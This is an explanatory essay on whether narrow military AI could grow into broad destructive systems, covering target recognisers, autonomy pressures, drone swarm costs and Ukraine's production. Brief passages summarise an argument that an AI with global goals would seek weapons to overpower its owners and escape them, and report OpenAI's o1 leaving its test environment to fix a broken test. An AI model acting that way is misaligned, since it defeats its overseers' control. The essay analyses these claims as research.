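# Could narrow military AI grow into broadly capable destructive systems, and how is its spread prevented?

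## What narrow military AI is, and what it would mean for it to become broad

Military AI is software that does work in armed forces that once needed human perception or judgement, such as finding a tank in an aerial photograph, steering a missile in its last seconds of flight or sorting intercepted messages. Most of it is narrow, meaning that each system does one task or a small family of similar tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives chess programs as a civilian example of narrow AI. General-purpose AI can handle many different tasks, and ChatGPT is the best-known example.

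Some people worry that narrow military AI will become broad, so that software that labels vehicles today could later monitor a whole population or help attack a power grid. How plausible this is depends on what the software consists of and on what "broad" means, because a system can be broad in one sense but not in others.

### How a target-recognition model works

A target-recognition model takes in an image from a camera or radar and returns the type of vehicle in it. Modern versions are neural networks, which pass the pixels through layers of simple computing units. Early layers respond to edges and basic shapes, and later layers respond to combinations of them. Each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight. Together, the weights are what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

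Training determines those numbers. Developers start with labelled images, to which someone has attached the right answer. The main public collection, MSTAR, dates from the late 1990s and holds radar images of ten military vehicles, including the T-72 tank and the BTR-70 troop carrier. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) used 3,671 of these images for training and 3,203 others for testing.

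For each image a network of this kind computes ten scores, z₁ to z₁₀, one per vehicle. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀)]

The error on that image is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct vehicle. If p is 0.9, the error is about 0.1, and if p is 0.1, it is about 2.3. An algorithm then works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. After 30 passes through the training images, Shaya's network named the right vehicle in 99.1% of the test images.

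The developer fixes the list of ten before training, and the ten probabilities always add up to one. The model therefore labels even a radar image of a school bus as one of the ten military vehicles, though perhaps with a low probability. Developers can add a label for everything else. One infrared data set in *FDCT* (2025), a paper on classifying targets from several sensors at once, has six vehicle labels and a seventh, "unknown". But the model has to learn this label from examples too, and the label does not tell the user what the object is.

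A network can misidentify even the vehicles on its list if some training images are missing. In another of Shaya's experiments, the network had to tell apart 40 civilian vehicle types. It was trained on radar images of thirty types from both a steep and a shallow angle, 45 degrees apart, but saw the other ten only from the shallow angle. On steep images of those ten, it was right 9.0% of the time, and 89.5% of the time it named one of the thirty. When it was trained without steep images of any type, its accuracy on steep images of the same ten was higher, at 22.4%. So the system can perform well on other vehicles and still give the wrong name where it lacks examples.

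A recogniser may also score well partly by using the background rather than the vehicle. Shaya blanked out the middle of the MSTAR images, leaving only a thin frame of ground, and a network trained on these frames still got 73.3% right, where guessing would give 10%. On the 40-type collection, accuracy was 96.8% on the kinds of terrain in the training images and 22.8% on new terrain. These results come from public test collections, so they provide little direct evidence about secret fielded systems, which may have far better data. But they suggest that a recogniser can do a narrower task than its name implies.

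Models trained on civilian images carry over only partly to military ones. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), a group from European defence firms and laboratories, tested eight publicly available detector designs on 3,316 video frames of people and vehicles, including tanks, from sites in France and Norway. The best reached an average precision of 29.3%, on a measure that rewards finding every object and penalises false alarms. Some failures were trivial, such as a box around a tank that left out the gun barrel. Further training on civilian drone footage raised the same detector's score on aerial views from 18.7% to 25.8%, but lowered it on ground views from 29.7% to 21.9%. The group concluded that training on military images is still crucial.

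Such images are hard to obtain. Boulanin (2025) notes in *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* that the people who label them will probably need a security clearance, which can take months to get, and often military expertise too.

The fixed list is a design choice, and detectors can be built without one. YOLO-World, one of the detectors that Liezenga and colleagues tested, accepts a list of object names from the user after training. It came close to the best score, but the test counted only two categories, "person" and "vehicle", so it doesn't show how well the detector would do with a longer military list.

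### Other military uses, and general-purpose models

Recognition is one of several military uses of AI. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, groups the current and likely uses into intelligence, decision support, weapons and cyber operations.

In intelligence analysis, AI is attractive because it can process more data than human analysts can. The satellite company Maxar told the Washington think tank CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its imagery. A similar backlog led to Project Maven, which, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, was the Pentagon's first attempt to deploy deep learning in a combat theatre. Decision-support software goes further and proposes what to do, for instance by ranking the aircraft that could reach a target in time.

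In weapons, AI helps with navigation and with terminal guidance, the last stretch of flight in which a drone or missile steers itself onto its target. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States have argued over rules for such weapons at the United Nations for years. Cyber operations use AI to find weaknesses in computer systems, either to repair them or to break in.

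A general-purpose model, or foundation model, differs from a target recogniser in its training data and possible outputs. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* lists between 233 and 299 training images for each target.

That 2026 work covers ten vehicles and one simple test shape. Developers first train a general-purpose model on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The computing power needed to train and run AI is called compute. Developers can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job.

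The output also differs. A large language model, the kind of general-purpose model behind ChatGPT, produces text one fragment at a time. It can combine a fixed set of fragments in practically unlimited ways, so it can answer questions that no developer wrote down in advance. Models that handle both pictures and text can describe a scene. Boulanin gives the example of a robot that detects people running towards an object. A recogniser returns "person" and "object", while a general-purpose model can also suggest why the people are running, though its explanation may be wrong. Boulanin judged in April 2025 that such models were too unreliable for critical functions in weapons. They have improved a good deal since, but in early 2026 Bengio and colleagues still found them uneven, strong on graduate-level science questions and weak at counting the objects in an image.

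### Range, autonomy and reach

A system can be broad in its range, its autonomy or its reach. Range is how many different kinds of task it can do. Autonomy is how much it does without a person deciding each step. Reach is how many people, places or machines it can observe or affect.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) score several systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy and on generality, the range of tasks a system can do. They show that one system can be more autonomous than another but less general. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, since it drives without a human at the wheel but does little else. ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot, gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality, since it needed a person to set each task but could translate, advise and write code.

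Autonomy, range of tasks and reach also vary separately in military and police systems. A guided munition that finds its own way to a ship has high autonomy but a very narrow range of tasks, and its reach is one ship. A camera network with face recognition also does a single task, comparing faces with a list, and it may leave every decision about what to do next to an officer, yet it can cover a city.

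Reach resembles what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call efficacy, a system's power to change its surroundings, but reach also counts the people a system observes. On their efficacy scale, any system that only observes scores zero, whether it is one webcam or a network watching ten million people.

That is also why surveillance belongs in a discussion of destructive systems. An attack on a person begins with finding that person, so a system that can find anyone in a city makes it easier for whoever controls it to arrest or kill them. The technology also overlaps. The detectors that Liezenga and colleagues tested detect people and vehicles in the same pass, and they performed best on people close to the camera. Both uses were at issue in one contract dispute. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the AI company Anthropic refused in 2026 to drop terms that restricted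 the Pentagon's use of its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous lethal weapons.

### Dual use and proliferation

A dual-use technology is useful for both civilian and military purposes. The detectors in the European test are a clear example. Most of them were trained on a collection of everyday photographs with labels such as "apple", "clock" and "suitcase", and defence firms started from the same public software as everyone else. Lonergan compares AI with electricity rather than with nuclear weapons, because it works as a part of other things, and notes that private companies lead its development. Both points make arms control harder for AI than for objects that only armies want.

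Proliferation is the spread of a weapon or capability to more states, groups or individuals. Tanks have to be shipped, but model weights are a file that can be copied, and a copy works as well as the original for anyone with enough compute to run it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Others keep their weights private, as many companies do for frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. The adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. If a frontier model can first plan a certain cyberattack in January, and a model that anyone can download can do so in October, defenders have had nine months to prepare.

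### Three routes to breadth

A narrow military system could become broad by learning, by integration or through a general-purpose model.

Learning would mean that the system itself acquires abilities nobody trained it to have. Large models sometimes show abilities that their developers did not predict, which Bengio and colleagues call emergent capabilities. This would be difficult for a recogniser with ten outputs. More pictures of tanks can change its weights, but they don't add an eleventh output, and in the usual design the weights stop changing when training stops.

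Integration means people joining separate sensors, models and weapons into one working system, which doesn't require any of the parts to learn anything. CSIS describes how Maven Smart System, the software platform that came out of Project Maven, puts detections from drones and satellites on the same screen as the controls for ordering a strike. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out more generally that the same model can have a very different profile once people give it new tools or put it in a new setting.

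The last route is for armed forces to adopt general-purpose models from civilian companies, either to replace narrow systems or to work alongside them. Boulanin writes that such models might help weapons interpret whole scenes, take orders in ordinary speech, and cope to some extent with situations their designers did not foresee. Boulanin expected armed forces to move slowly and start with support functions, partly because they feared an enemy could plant false examples in the training data. But Boulanin also warned that rivalry between states and the companies' need for revenue could speed up adoption. Claude has since supplied the language functions of Maven Smart System, and CSIS cites reports of its use in the war in Iran. In this role, the model helps the people who choose targets rather than running inside the weapon.

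In practice the routes can overlap, since a general-purpose model can't use sensors until somebody connects it to them. They are still worth distinguishing because different people control the decisive step in each. If systems grow by learning, that step happens during training. Integration is a choice that defence ministries and their contractors make, often one data feed at a time. General-purpose models involve companies whose main customers are civilians.

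## Would narrow systems grow broad by themselves, or be made broad by people?

A finished target recogniser normally stops learning, so it won't learn military strategy during use. A stronger reason for worry, which can be called the competition view, is that competition between armed forces may reward whoever replaces narrow, supervised systems with broader ones that act alone. The rival human-choice view is that narrow systems stay narrow, and military AI becomes broad only where people join systems together or bring in general-purpose models.

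### The competition view

Several authors have supplied parts of this argument, though none of them makes all of it. At its strongest it runs as follows:

1. In war, the side that decides faster or better gains a large advantage.
2. Software that acts is faster than software that only advises a person, and it can also learn better.
3. Armed forces will therefore hand over one decision after another, because those that refuse fall behind.
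4. These decisions are of many kinds, from aiming a weapon to supplying an army and planning a campaign, so the software that takes them over must have a wide range.
5. Competition therefore turns narrow military systems into broad and highly autonomous ones, even if no government wants that.

The case for the second and third premises comes mainly from *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by the writer Gwern. A tool AI answers questions and leaves the action to a person, as Google Maps does when it lists routes, while an agent AI also carries out the action. Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed tool AI as the safer design, pointed out that both calculate which action would best serve some goal and differ only in whether they display that action or execute it. Gwern replied that agents would outcompete tools.

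One reason to remove human approval from a military system is speed, and the gain from removing it grows as the software improves. Suppose software takes nine minutes to find a target and an officer takes one minute to approve the strike. Removing the officer would save a tenth of the time. If better software finds the target in six seconds, the officer accounts for about 91% of the delay, and removing the officer makes the process eleven times as fast. In general, if a person takes up a share h of the total time, improving the software alone cannot make the process more than 1/h times as fast. This is Amdahl's law. Gwern applies it to financial trading, where if a human overseer causes half the delay, improving the program can at most double the overall speed.

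People may also stop adding much to the quality of decisions. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as misclicks. Gwern saw similar pressure in the American drone programme, which was so busy that the Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots. There were signs that the pilots' control was becoming a formality.

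The essay's less obvious argument is that acting helps a program learn. A program that can choose its own training examples often needs far fewer of them. A simple case is finding the cut-off point on a line that separates two classes. To reduce its error to ε, a program needs on the order of 1/ε examples if they are random, but only on the order of log(1/ε) if it chooses them, because each well-chosen example halves the stretch of line where the cut-off could be. For an error of 1%, that is roughly 100 examples against seven. Acting can also produce data that nobody has collected. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions that never appeared in the human games.

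These are good reasons to expect more autonomy, but much weaker reasons to expect a wider range of abilities. Self-play made AlphaGo better at Go and at nothing else. A vehicle recogniser that could request more pictures of the tanks it confuses would get better at recognising vehicles. Gwern describes a series of such improvements, in which an image classifier gains control over where it looks, what it trains on and finally how it is built, but remains an image classifier. Gwern also accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the danger of someone hacking a whole drone fleet could slow or stop the adoption of agents.

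*Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, a 2018 book chapter by Turchin and Denkenberger, gives more support to the fourth premise, that war demands many kinds of task. They argue that advanced AI and national defence are converging. An AI with global goals would have a reason to acquire weapons, so that it could overpower rivals such as its owners, states and other AI projects. Meanwhile, armed forces that start with AI in drones go on to use it for targeting, logistics, communication and strategic planning. They also expect military projects to move fastest, because an AI that had to escape from its owners while improving itself would face more obstacles than one whose owners helped it, and the owners most eager to help an AI gain power would probably be military.

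To illustrate how a military system's role might expand, Turchin and Denkenberger quote a character in Stanisław Lem's 1959 novel *The Investigation*, who imagines a strategic computer on each side of the Cold War. Each computer needs more and more data about society, and soon calls for more steel of a certain sort and for loans to pay for it. If a parliament stops to debate the loans, the other side may pull ahead, so parliaments lose their say. Turchin and Denkenberger add that companies and universities, by contrast, lead the real race, and that democracies have shown little wish to let a computer govern.

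The chapter gives less support than it may seem to for the literal claim that narrow weapons grow into general ones. Turchin and Denkenberger explicitly set aside robots run by narrow AI and discuss large systems closer to general intelligence. They predict that armies will use narrow AI for more military functions, but they give no mechanism by which a targeting program would turn into a planner. They also doubt that AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, could do an army commander's job. They note that many wars were won by breaking the earlier "rules" of war, so a program would need to generalise well beyond games.

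Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, sort AI into three levels. Narrow AI includes game-playing programs, self-driving cars and autonomous military drones. "Young" AI is slightly above human level and has begun to improve itself, and "mature" AI has taken over the world. In their account, narrow AI depends mainly on people and can't improve itself, though it may be superhuman at one thing, such as finding flaws in software. At the narrow level, their table of possible catastrophes lists human error, human malice and reckless risk-taking, but not an AI whose own goals clash with human ones.

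Even self-improving ransomware, the entry that looks like an exception, is broadened by people. Ransomware is malicious software that extorts money from its victims, and in the scenario Turchin and Denkenberger describe, it uses its money to pay people to add new capabilities. Their timeline also assumes that human creators will probably assist the earliest stage of true self-improvement.

More recent arguments for the competition view rely on general-purpose models. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, argues that models behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective, and adds that AI companies are trying to build agents because their customers want them. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. These points are evidence that competition favours autonomy. But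 o1 could already do many kinds of task, so its case doesn't show a narrow system becoming broad.

### The human-choice view

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that advanced AI is better pictured as a growing collection of services than as a single mind. Each service has a bounded task, such as translating a text or proposing an engineering design. Improving a system at its task tends to concentrate it on that task, because developers have reason to remove computation spent on anything else. This remains true when the system has broad knowledge. For example, some knowledge of history and chemistry may improve a program's translations without giving it any task besides translation.

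Drexler also separates the systems that do a job from the process that builds them. Self-driving cars can send their driving data to a central development team, which uses it to train the next version, so the cars themselves don't need to be able to learn. The same arrangement would suit drones, since an army could learn from every flight without letting any drone rewrite its own software.

Together with later work on general-purpose models, this gives the following argument:

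1. Training a system for a bounded task makes it better at that task and doesn't add unrelated ones.
2. An armed force that wants more functions can join existing systems together or adapt a general-purpose model, and either is easier than making a narrow system grow.
3. Civilian companies are already paying to develop general-purpose models.
4. The need for speed is a reason to automate tactical decisions, but leaders have both the time and the motive to keep strategic ones.
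5. Narrow military systems therefore stay narrow, and military AI becomes broad where people combine systems or adopt broader models.

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) support the first premise in *Mind the Gap*. They write that deep neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data, and that this is why commercial laboratories work with armed forces to fine-tune general-purpose models on military data. The claim is too sweeping for large language models, because it is hard to define which tasks fall outside the training data of a model trained on much of the internet. It fits narrow recognition systems better. Shaya's radar network, for instance, usually misidentified a vehicle when its training data had no steep-angle views of that type.

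Khlaaf and colleagues describe general-purpose models entering the work of finding targets. They treat Lavender and Gospel, two AI systems used in targeting in Gaza, as a precedent in which error-prone predictions about people contributed to many civilian deaths. Neither system is a general-purpose model, they note, but newer proposals do involve such models. One would use pictures from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to help Pentagon computers recognise battlefield conditions. The defence contractor Primer Technologies advertised software that writes targeting reports from publicly available information. Proposals and advertisements are weak evidence that the products worked, but they show how companies expected armed forces to gain new functions. Claude's later role in Maven Smart System followed the same pattern.

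Drexler's report predates the boom in general-purpose models, and this leaves a gap in it. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written four years later (CAIS stands for "comprehensive AI services"), argues that training a separate model for each task is extremely wasteful. It gives an invented example. Suppose that automating one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general-purpose model costs $999 billion once and then $1 billion to adapt to each task. For n tasks, the two approaches cost, in billions of dollars:

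separate models: 1,000 × n

one shared model: 999 + n

The costs are equal for one task. Separate models for ten tasks cost $10 trillion, while the shared model costs $1.009 trillion. An organisation that has paid for the first task can therefore add others cheaply, so the range of tasks its AI can do could widen suddenly.

The essay still predicts that specialised models will survive, because general-purpose models cost more to run. After adapting a model to a task, a developer will want to shrink it as far as the task allows. Size matters for weapons too, since a small drone has limited computing power and battery. A military might therefore run a general-purpose model at headquarters and narrow models, perhaps derived from it, on its drones. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, lists the trend towards very large models as a topic Drexler says little about. It also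 raises the question of what happens where people would want agents, and weapons are an obvious case.

OpenAI supports the third premise, in which it has a commercial interest. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) exclude narrow uses such as image recognition and the last phase of targeting from their study, because they think general models may do more to change international security. They add that the boundary between narrow and general systems is blurring as more general systems replace specialised functions. They cite more than $100 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. By comparison, the Pentagon's 2025 budget for research, development and testing of every kind of technology was about $140 billion.

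Their short history of the field also supports the human-choice view, though they don't use it for that purpose. In 2012 a network with eight layers clearly beat earlier methods at recognising images. Soon afterwards, networks learned to play Atari video games by trial and error, and AlphaGo followed in 2016. Large language models then moved the field from narrow applications to general ones. The field became much broader because people built a new system at each stage, with different training data or a different design, rather than because a narrow system such as AlphaGo became general by itself.

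Pruet and colleagues also observe that frontier models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time. An army that buys a newer model to summarise reports may therefore also get one that is better at coding, without having asked for that. This complicates the human-choice view because, although people still choose to install the model, they may not know everything it can do.

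### How much would competition force armies to hand over?

Drexler agrees with Gwern that when decisions must be fast, as in missile guidance or financial trading, a side that keeps a person in the loop may lose. Drexler thinks strategy is different because the stakes are higher and there is more time. Software that can make an excellent decision can also offer a leader several excellent options. People can also control strategy and still allow for a quick response. The United States, for example, has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, and that strategy provides for very rapid retaliation.

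The weak point in Drexler's argument is that choosing from a list may take little judgment. Drexler allows that a leader short of time might scan the options and make "a quick, gut choice". If the leader can't judge the options, and software also decided which ones to leave out, this is close to the rubber stamp that Gwern described. Drexler shows that leaders needn't give up formal authority, but not that they will keep the knowledge to use it well.

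Competition may also work more slowly than Gwern's argument implies. The national security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed often said the decisive factor was whether armed forces can fit AI into their rules, training and operations. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared the problem to a feast in front of someone whose jaw is wired shut. Armies that struggle to use software they have already bought will not hand over decisions to AI as fast as trading firms do. But the experts also warned that AI could shorten the time available for decisions and remove human judgement from critical ones.

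### The disputed premises

Both views predict more autonomy in fast, tactical tasks, so a missile interceptor that fires without waiting for an operator is evidence for neither. They part on four points:

| Disputed premise | Evidence for the competition view | Evidence for the human-choice view |
|---|---|---|
| Training for one task adds unrelated abilities | A model trained only to recognise vehicles does well at an unrelated task | It does no better than an untrained model until developers add suitable data |
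| Pressure for autonomy is also pressure for range | Successive versions of a weapon gain autonomy and new kinds of task together | Autonomy rises while the list of tasks stays the same |
| Competition takes strategic decisions away from people | Commanders approve almost everything the software proposes, errors included | Commanders catch errors, reject proposals and change the goals |
| Systems can widen without a human decision | Software acquires tools, data or new components that nobody approved | Each new function goes back to an order, contract or update that a person approved |

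Experiments can test the first point directly. A negative result would rule out the crudest form of the competition view, in which a recognition system teaches itself new skills. It would not refute Gwern's argument, which doesn't depend on that happening.

The second point matters more, and so far the competition view has the weaker case on it. Its best examples of successful autonomy, in trading, chess and Go, are all narrow. An army needs many kinds of tasks done, but it can assign them to many systems. The competition view would need evidence that one broad system outperforms a well-connected set of narrow ones by enough to force armies to switch. The cost figures in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* suggest how that could happen, though the broad system would then be a general-purpose model that somebody bought.

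Approval rates alone can't settle the third point, because a commander who accepts 98% of proposals may be approving them without checking, or may have very good software. A better test would be to insert known errors into an exercise and count how many the staff catch, both with plenty of time and under pressure.

On the fourth point, Drexler's own model could support the other side. Drexler suggests that software could represent every task and service as a position on a kind of map, with similar ones close together. Each request would go to the nearest service. If none was close enough, a development service would train a new one to fill the gap. Drexler regards a collection that can grow in this way as general intelligence, even though each service in it is narrow.

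Drexler expects people to guide the development of applications, in which case they would still be adding the breadth. But a defence ministry could automate that step too, for example by letting a command system have a new recogniser built whenever it detects an unfamiliar vehicle. The system as a whole would then grow broader, although each component stayed narrow. People would have decided to allow this, but they might not decide which functions were added afterwards. A review of such a system should check whether a person has to approve each new component before it runs.

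## Can narrow weapons cause mass harm without becoming broad?

The competition view and the human-choice view differ on how military AI would become broadly capable. Writers who hold a third view, the scale view, think breadth doesn't matter, because a weapon that does only one thing, such as flying at a person and exploding, can do enormous harm if somebody makes enough copies of it.

### Weapons that need no operator

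In *Robots in war*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2016) calls a weapon scalable if its owner can increase its impact simply by having more of it. Rifles are not scalable in this sense, because a million Kalashnikovs can kill a great many people only in the hands of a million soldiers, who need something like a whole country to support them. A million autonomous weapons need only a few people to buy and program them, because none needs a pilot.

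Each weapon can be fairly simple. It needs a vehicle, a way of seeing, some tactical skill and an explosive charge, and Russell (2022) argues in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that all of these existed by 2015. The weapon doesn't have to be very reliable either. Mistakes are unacceptable in a self-driving car, but a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough for an army, which can send three. If the three fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%.

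But copies of the same program often fail together. One jammer may stop all three, and a background that causes errors in one recogniser will probably cause them in its copies. On unfamiliar terrain, three copies of Shaya's radar network would have done little better than one.

Russell thinks a swarm might tempt an attacker more than a nuclear bomb would, because the attacker could kill only the men of a city, or only the members of one ethnic group, and leave the buildings standing. The killing could also grow from ten people to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious line. The NZ Herald quotes Russell as calling autonomous weapons "much more dangerous than nuclear weapons".

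Russell imagines a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, with a million of them fitting in one shipping container. Russell calls this scenario speculative, and it would require drones much smaller than the fully autonomous quadcopters possible in 2022. A 40-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres, so each of the million drones would have to fit in a cube about 4 cm wide. According to a World Economic Forum article (2022), quadcopters then had to measure around 50 cm to carry the computer and battery needed for full autonomy. If each one takes up a box 50 cm square and 15 cm high, the container holds about 1,800. The article adds that special-purpose chips could shrink such weapons to a few centimetres.

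### Would wars become more common?

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) worry more about the number of wars than about massacres by swarms. They assume that autonomous weapons will follow the basic ethics of war and kill no more civilians than human soldiers do, though they acknowledge that this is generous.

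A government that sends machines to fight loses fewer of its own people, so it loses less support at home when it attacks a weaker country. Between well-matched powers, small clashes become easier to start, and any of them could escalate. Better weapons make the problem worse because they can replace more soldiers. Suppose ten wars would each have killed 30,000 people. If autonomous weapons cut that to 20,000 per war but double the number of wars, total deaths rise from 300,000 to 400,000.

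Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that the fear of mass harm from narrow weapons rests on fewer assumptions about technology than fears of superhuman general AI. That seems right, because armies are already buying early versions of these weapons, which need only modest computing power. The V-Bat, a drone that can fly in autonomous swarms, runs on a small computing module of the kind that civilian robots use.

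But the argument rests on two larger assumptions about politics. The first is that soldiers' deaths seriously restrain governments, yet Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine through very heavy losses. The second is that the attacker's losses would stay low. Russell doubts that wars between robot armies would spare people, because wars end when one side can no longer bear the death and destruction. Simmons-Edler and colleagues themselves expect that a country unable to kill the attacker's soldiers may turn to terrorism and assassination instead.

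Breadth of capability still plays a part in the group's argument. They advise against putting large general-purpose models in weapons because such models would make it easier to build forces that fight with no people nearby. More specialised weapons can use smaller models, and the group expects these weapons to be easier to perfect and to fit into existing command systems.

### Could anyone build enough drones?

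Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, asked whether swarms could cause a global catastrophe, which they defined as at least a million deaths across several regions of the world within a few years at most. They judged this unlikely in the near term because production is limited and states already have other weapons of mass destruction at competitive prices.

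Maas and colleagues disagree with Russell partly because of the definition of global catastrophe they use. A swarm that killed 100,000 people in one city would not meet it, but they accept that further development could make mass-casualty attacks on cities possible. They quote the weapons analyst Zachary Kallenborn, who thinks swarms could match the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though not most modern nuclear weapons.

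On production, Maas and colleagues cited a 2019 forecast by the defence information company Janes that buyers worldwide would acquire just over 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. People bought about five million consumer drones in 2020, so Maas and colleagues acknowledged that catastrophe-scale attacks might become possible if the whole civilian drone industry switched to making weapons. They also acknowledged that a motivated state could raise output.

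Ukraine has since done so. President Zelensky said in July 2026 that the country was making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million, as Struck-Feshchenko (2026) reports in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*. At that rate, Ukraine makes as many drones in three days as Janes expected the world to buy in ten years. The comparison is loose because the figure comes from a wartime leader and probably includes many cheap drones that Janes wasn't counting, though the swarm argument is about cheap drones.

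Figures for drone use also suggest that production is no longer a firm barrier, at least for a state that organises its industry around drones. Ukraine's drone units recorded 819,737 video-confirmed strikes in 2025, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Army of Drones bonus program delivers results*, and passed a million for 2026 by mid-July. Russia launched over 100,000 drones at Ukraine in 2025, compared with about 15,000 in the previous two years combined, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Analysts record huge rise in Russian glide bomb, missile and drone strikes* (2025), which cites a Ukrainian state initiative and CSIS.

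People still seem to pilot most of these drones for at least part of the flight, though no public count appears to separate piloted from autonomous ones. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands could plausibly be operating within a few years. Euromaidan Press drew on more than a dozen interviews for *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* and found no weapon that could navigate, detect, select and strike without a pilot.

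Simmons-Edler and colleagues, by contrast, wrote in 2024 that fighters in Ukraine had already used weapons that made lethal decisions without direct human involvement. The difference may be partly one of definition. A person can fly a drone to the front and let it choose a target in the last kilometre. Such a drone doesn't do everything on the Euromaidan list, but it may well count as an autonomous weapon.

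The trend is towards more autonomy. In August 2026 Ukrainian troops could choose from 46 AI drone products on a state marketplace, and the defence ministry aimed to put machine vision and AI on every drone at the front, according to ForUA's *AI Has Begun to Control Drones on the Battlefield* (2026). Ukraine's principle is that a person stays involved in combat decisions. But its defence AI chief said that keeping people involved could eventually slow the systems down, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts new paradigm of warfare* (2026).

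The need for pilots limits how many drones a force can use at once much more than how many it can use in total. Suppose each flight takes half an hour of a pilot's time, so that 100,000 flights take 50,000 hours. An attacker who wants to finish within one hour needs 50,000 pilots. Spreading the same flights over a year of eight-hour days would take about 17 pilots, ignoring bad weather, preparation and losses. Removing the pilots therefore matters most for a sudden attack, the kind Russell fears, because a long war can produce mass casualties even with human pilots.

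### The arithmetic of a swarm

The cost estimate that Maas and colleagues discuss comes from the physicist Anthony Aguirre, and it makes a convenient starting case. Each drone costs $100, and delivery doubles the bill. Half the drones succeed, meaning that they work, get past any defences and hit someone, and each success causes one casualty. Then:

casualties = number of drones × share that succeed

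cost = number of drones × price × 2

With 200,000 drones, the attack causes 100,000 casualties and costs $40 million. The other rows of the table each change one input.

| Case | Drones | Price each | Share that succeed | Expected casualties | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 200,000 | $100 | 50% | 100,000 | $40 million |
| Ten times as many drones | 2,000,000 | $100 | 50% | 1,000,000 | $400 million |
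| Low price | 200,000 | $20 | 50% | 100,000 | $8 million |
| High price | 200,000 | $500 | 50% | 100,000 | $200 million |
| High success | 200,000 | $100 | 80% | 160,000 | $40 million |
| Low success | 200,000 | $100 | 3.6% | 7,200 | $40 million |

The low price is the bottom of the $20 to $50 range that Russell gave in 2017, according to Synced (2017). The high price comes from *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, an article on the drones in use in Ukraine. The 80% is Russell's figure for a weapon reliable enough for an army, and it excludes losses to defences.

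The 3.6% is a rough estimate from the war. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (2026) claimed in *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* that drone units had killed or seriously wounded about 193,500 Russian soldiers between January and mid-July. At 10 million a year, Ukrainian factories would have made about 5.4 million drones in that time, or 28 for each casualty.

The 3.6% figure is not a hit rate, because many of the drones are used for surveillance or against vehicles, and some are still in storage. Both numbers are also one side's wartime claims. Soldiers at the front have jammers and cover that people in a street lack, so a surprise attack on an unprepared city would probably have a higher rate than 3.6%, though perhaps only until the defenders adapted.

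The estimate varies widely when two inputs change together. On the starting assumptions, causing a million casualties would take two million drones, or about ten weeks of Ukraine's claimed output. At $500 a drone and a 3.6% success rate, it would take about 28 million drones, which is almost three years of output and would cost $28 billion. Not every casualty is a death, so deaths could still fall short of the million in the definition.

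An expected number of casualties can also mislead when the drones share a weakness. A 50% success rate could mean that half the drones get through every time. It could also mean that a single countermeasure has an even chance of stopping nearly all of them, so that an attack would cause either almost 200,000 casualties or almost none.

For comparison with the $40 million figure, Maas and colleagues cite estimates of $4.9 million for an American B61 nuclear bomb, without the aircraft, and $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean warhead. They conclude that swarms look less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so. That gives a nuclear power good reason not to pursue swarms for mass killing, but it is a weaker reason for a government that can't get nuclear material at any price. Maas and colleagues acknowledge that easier access could make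 swarms competitive. They doubt that an armed group could prepare a global-scale attack unnoticed.

### Why nuclear command may be the greater danger

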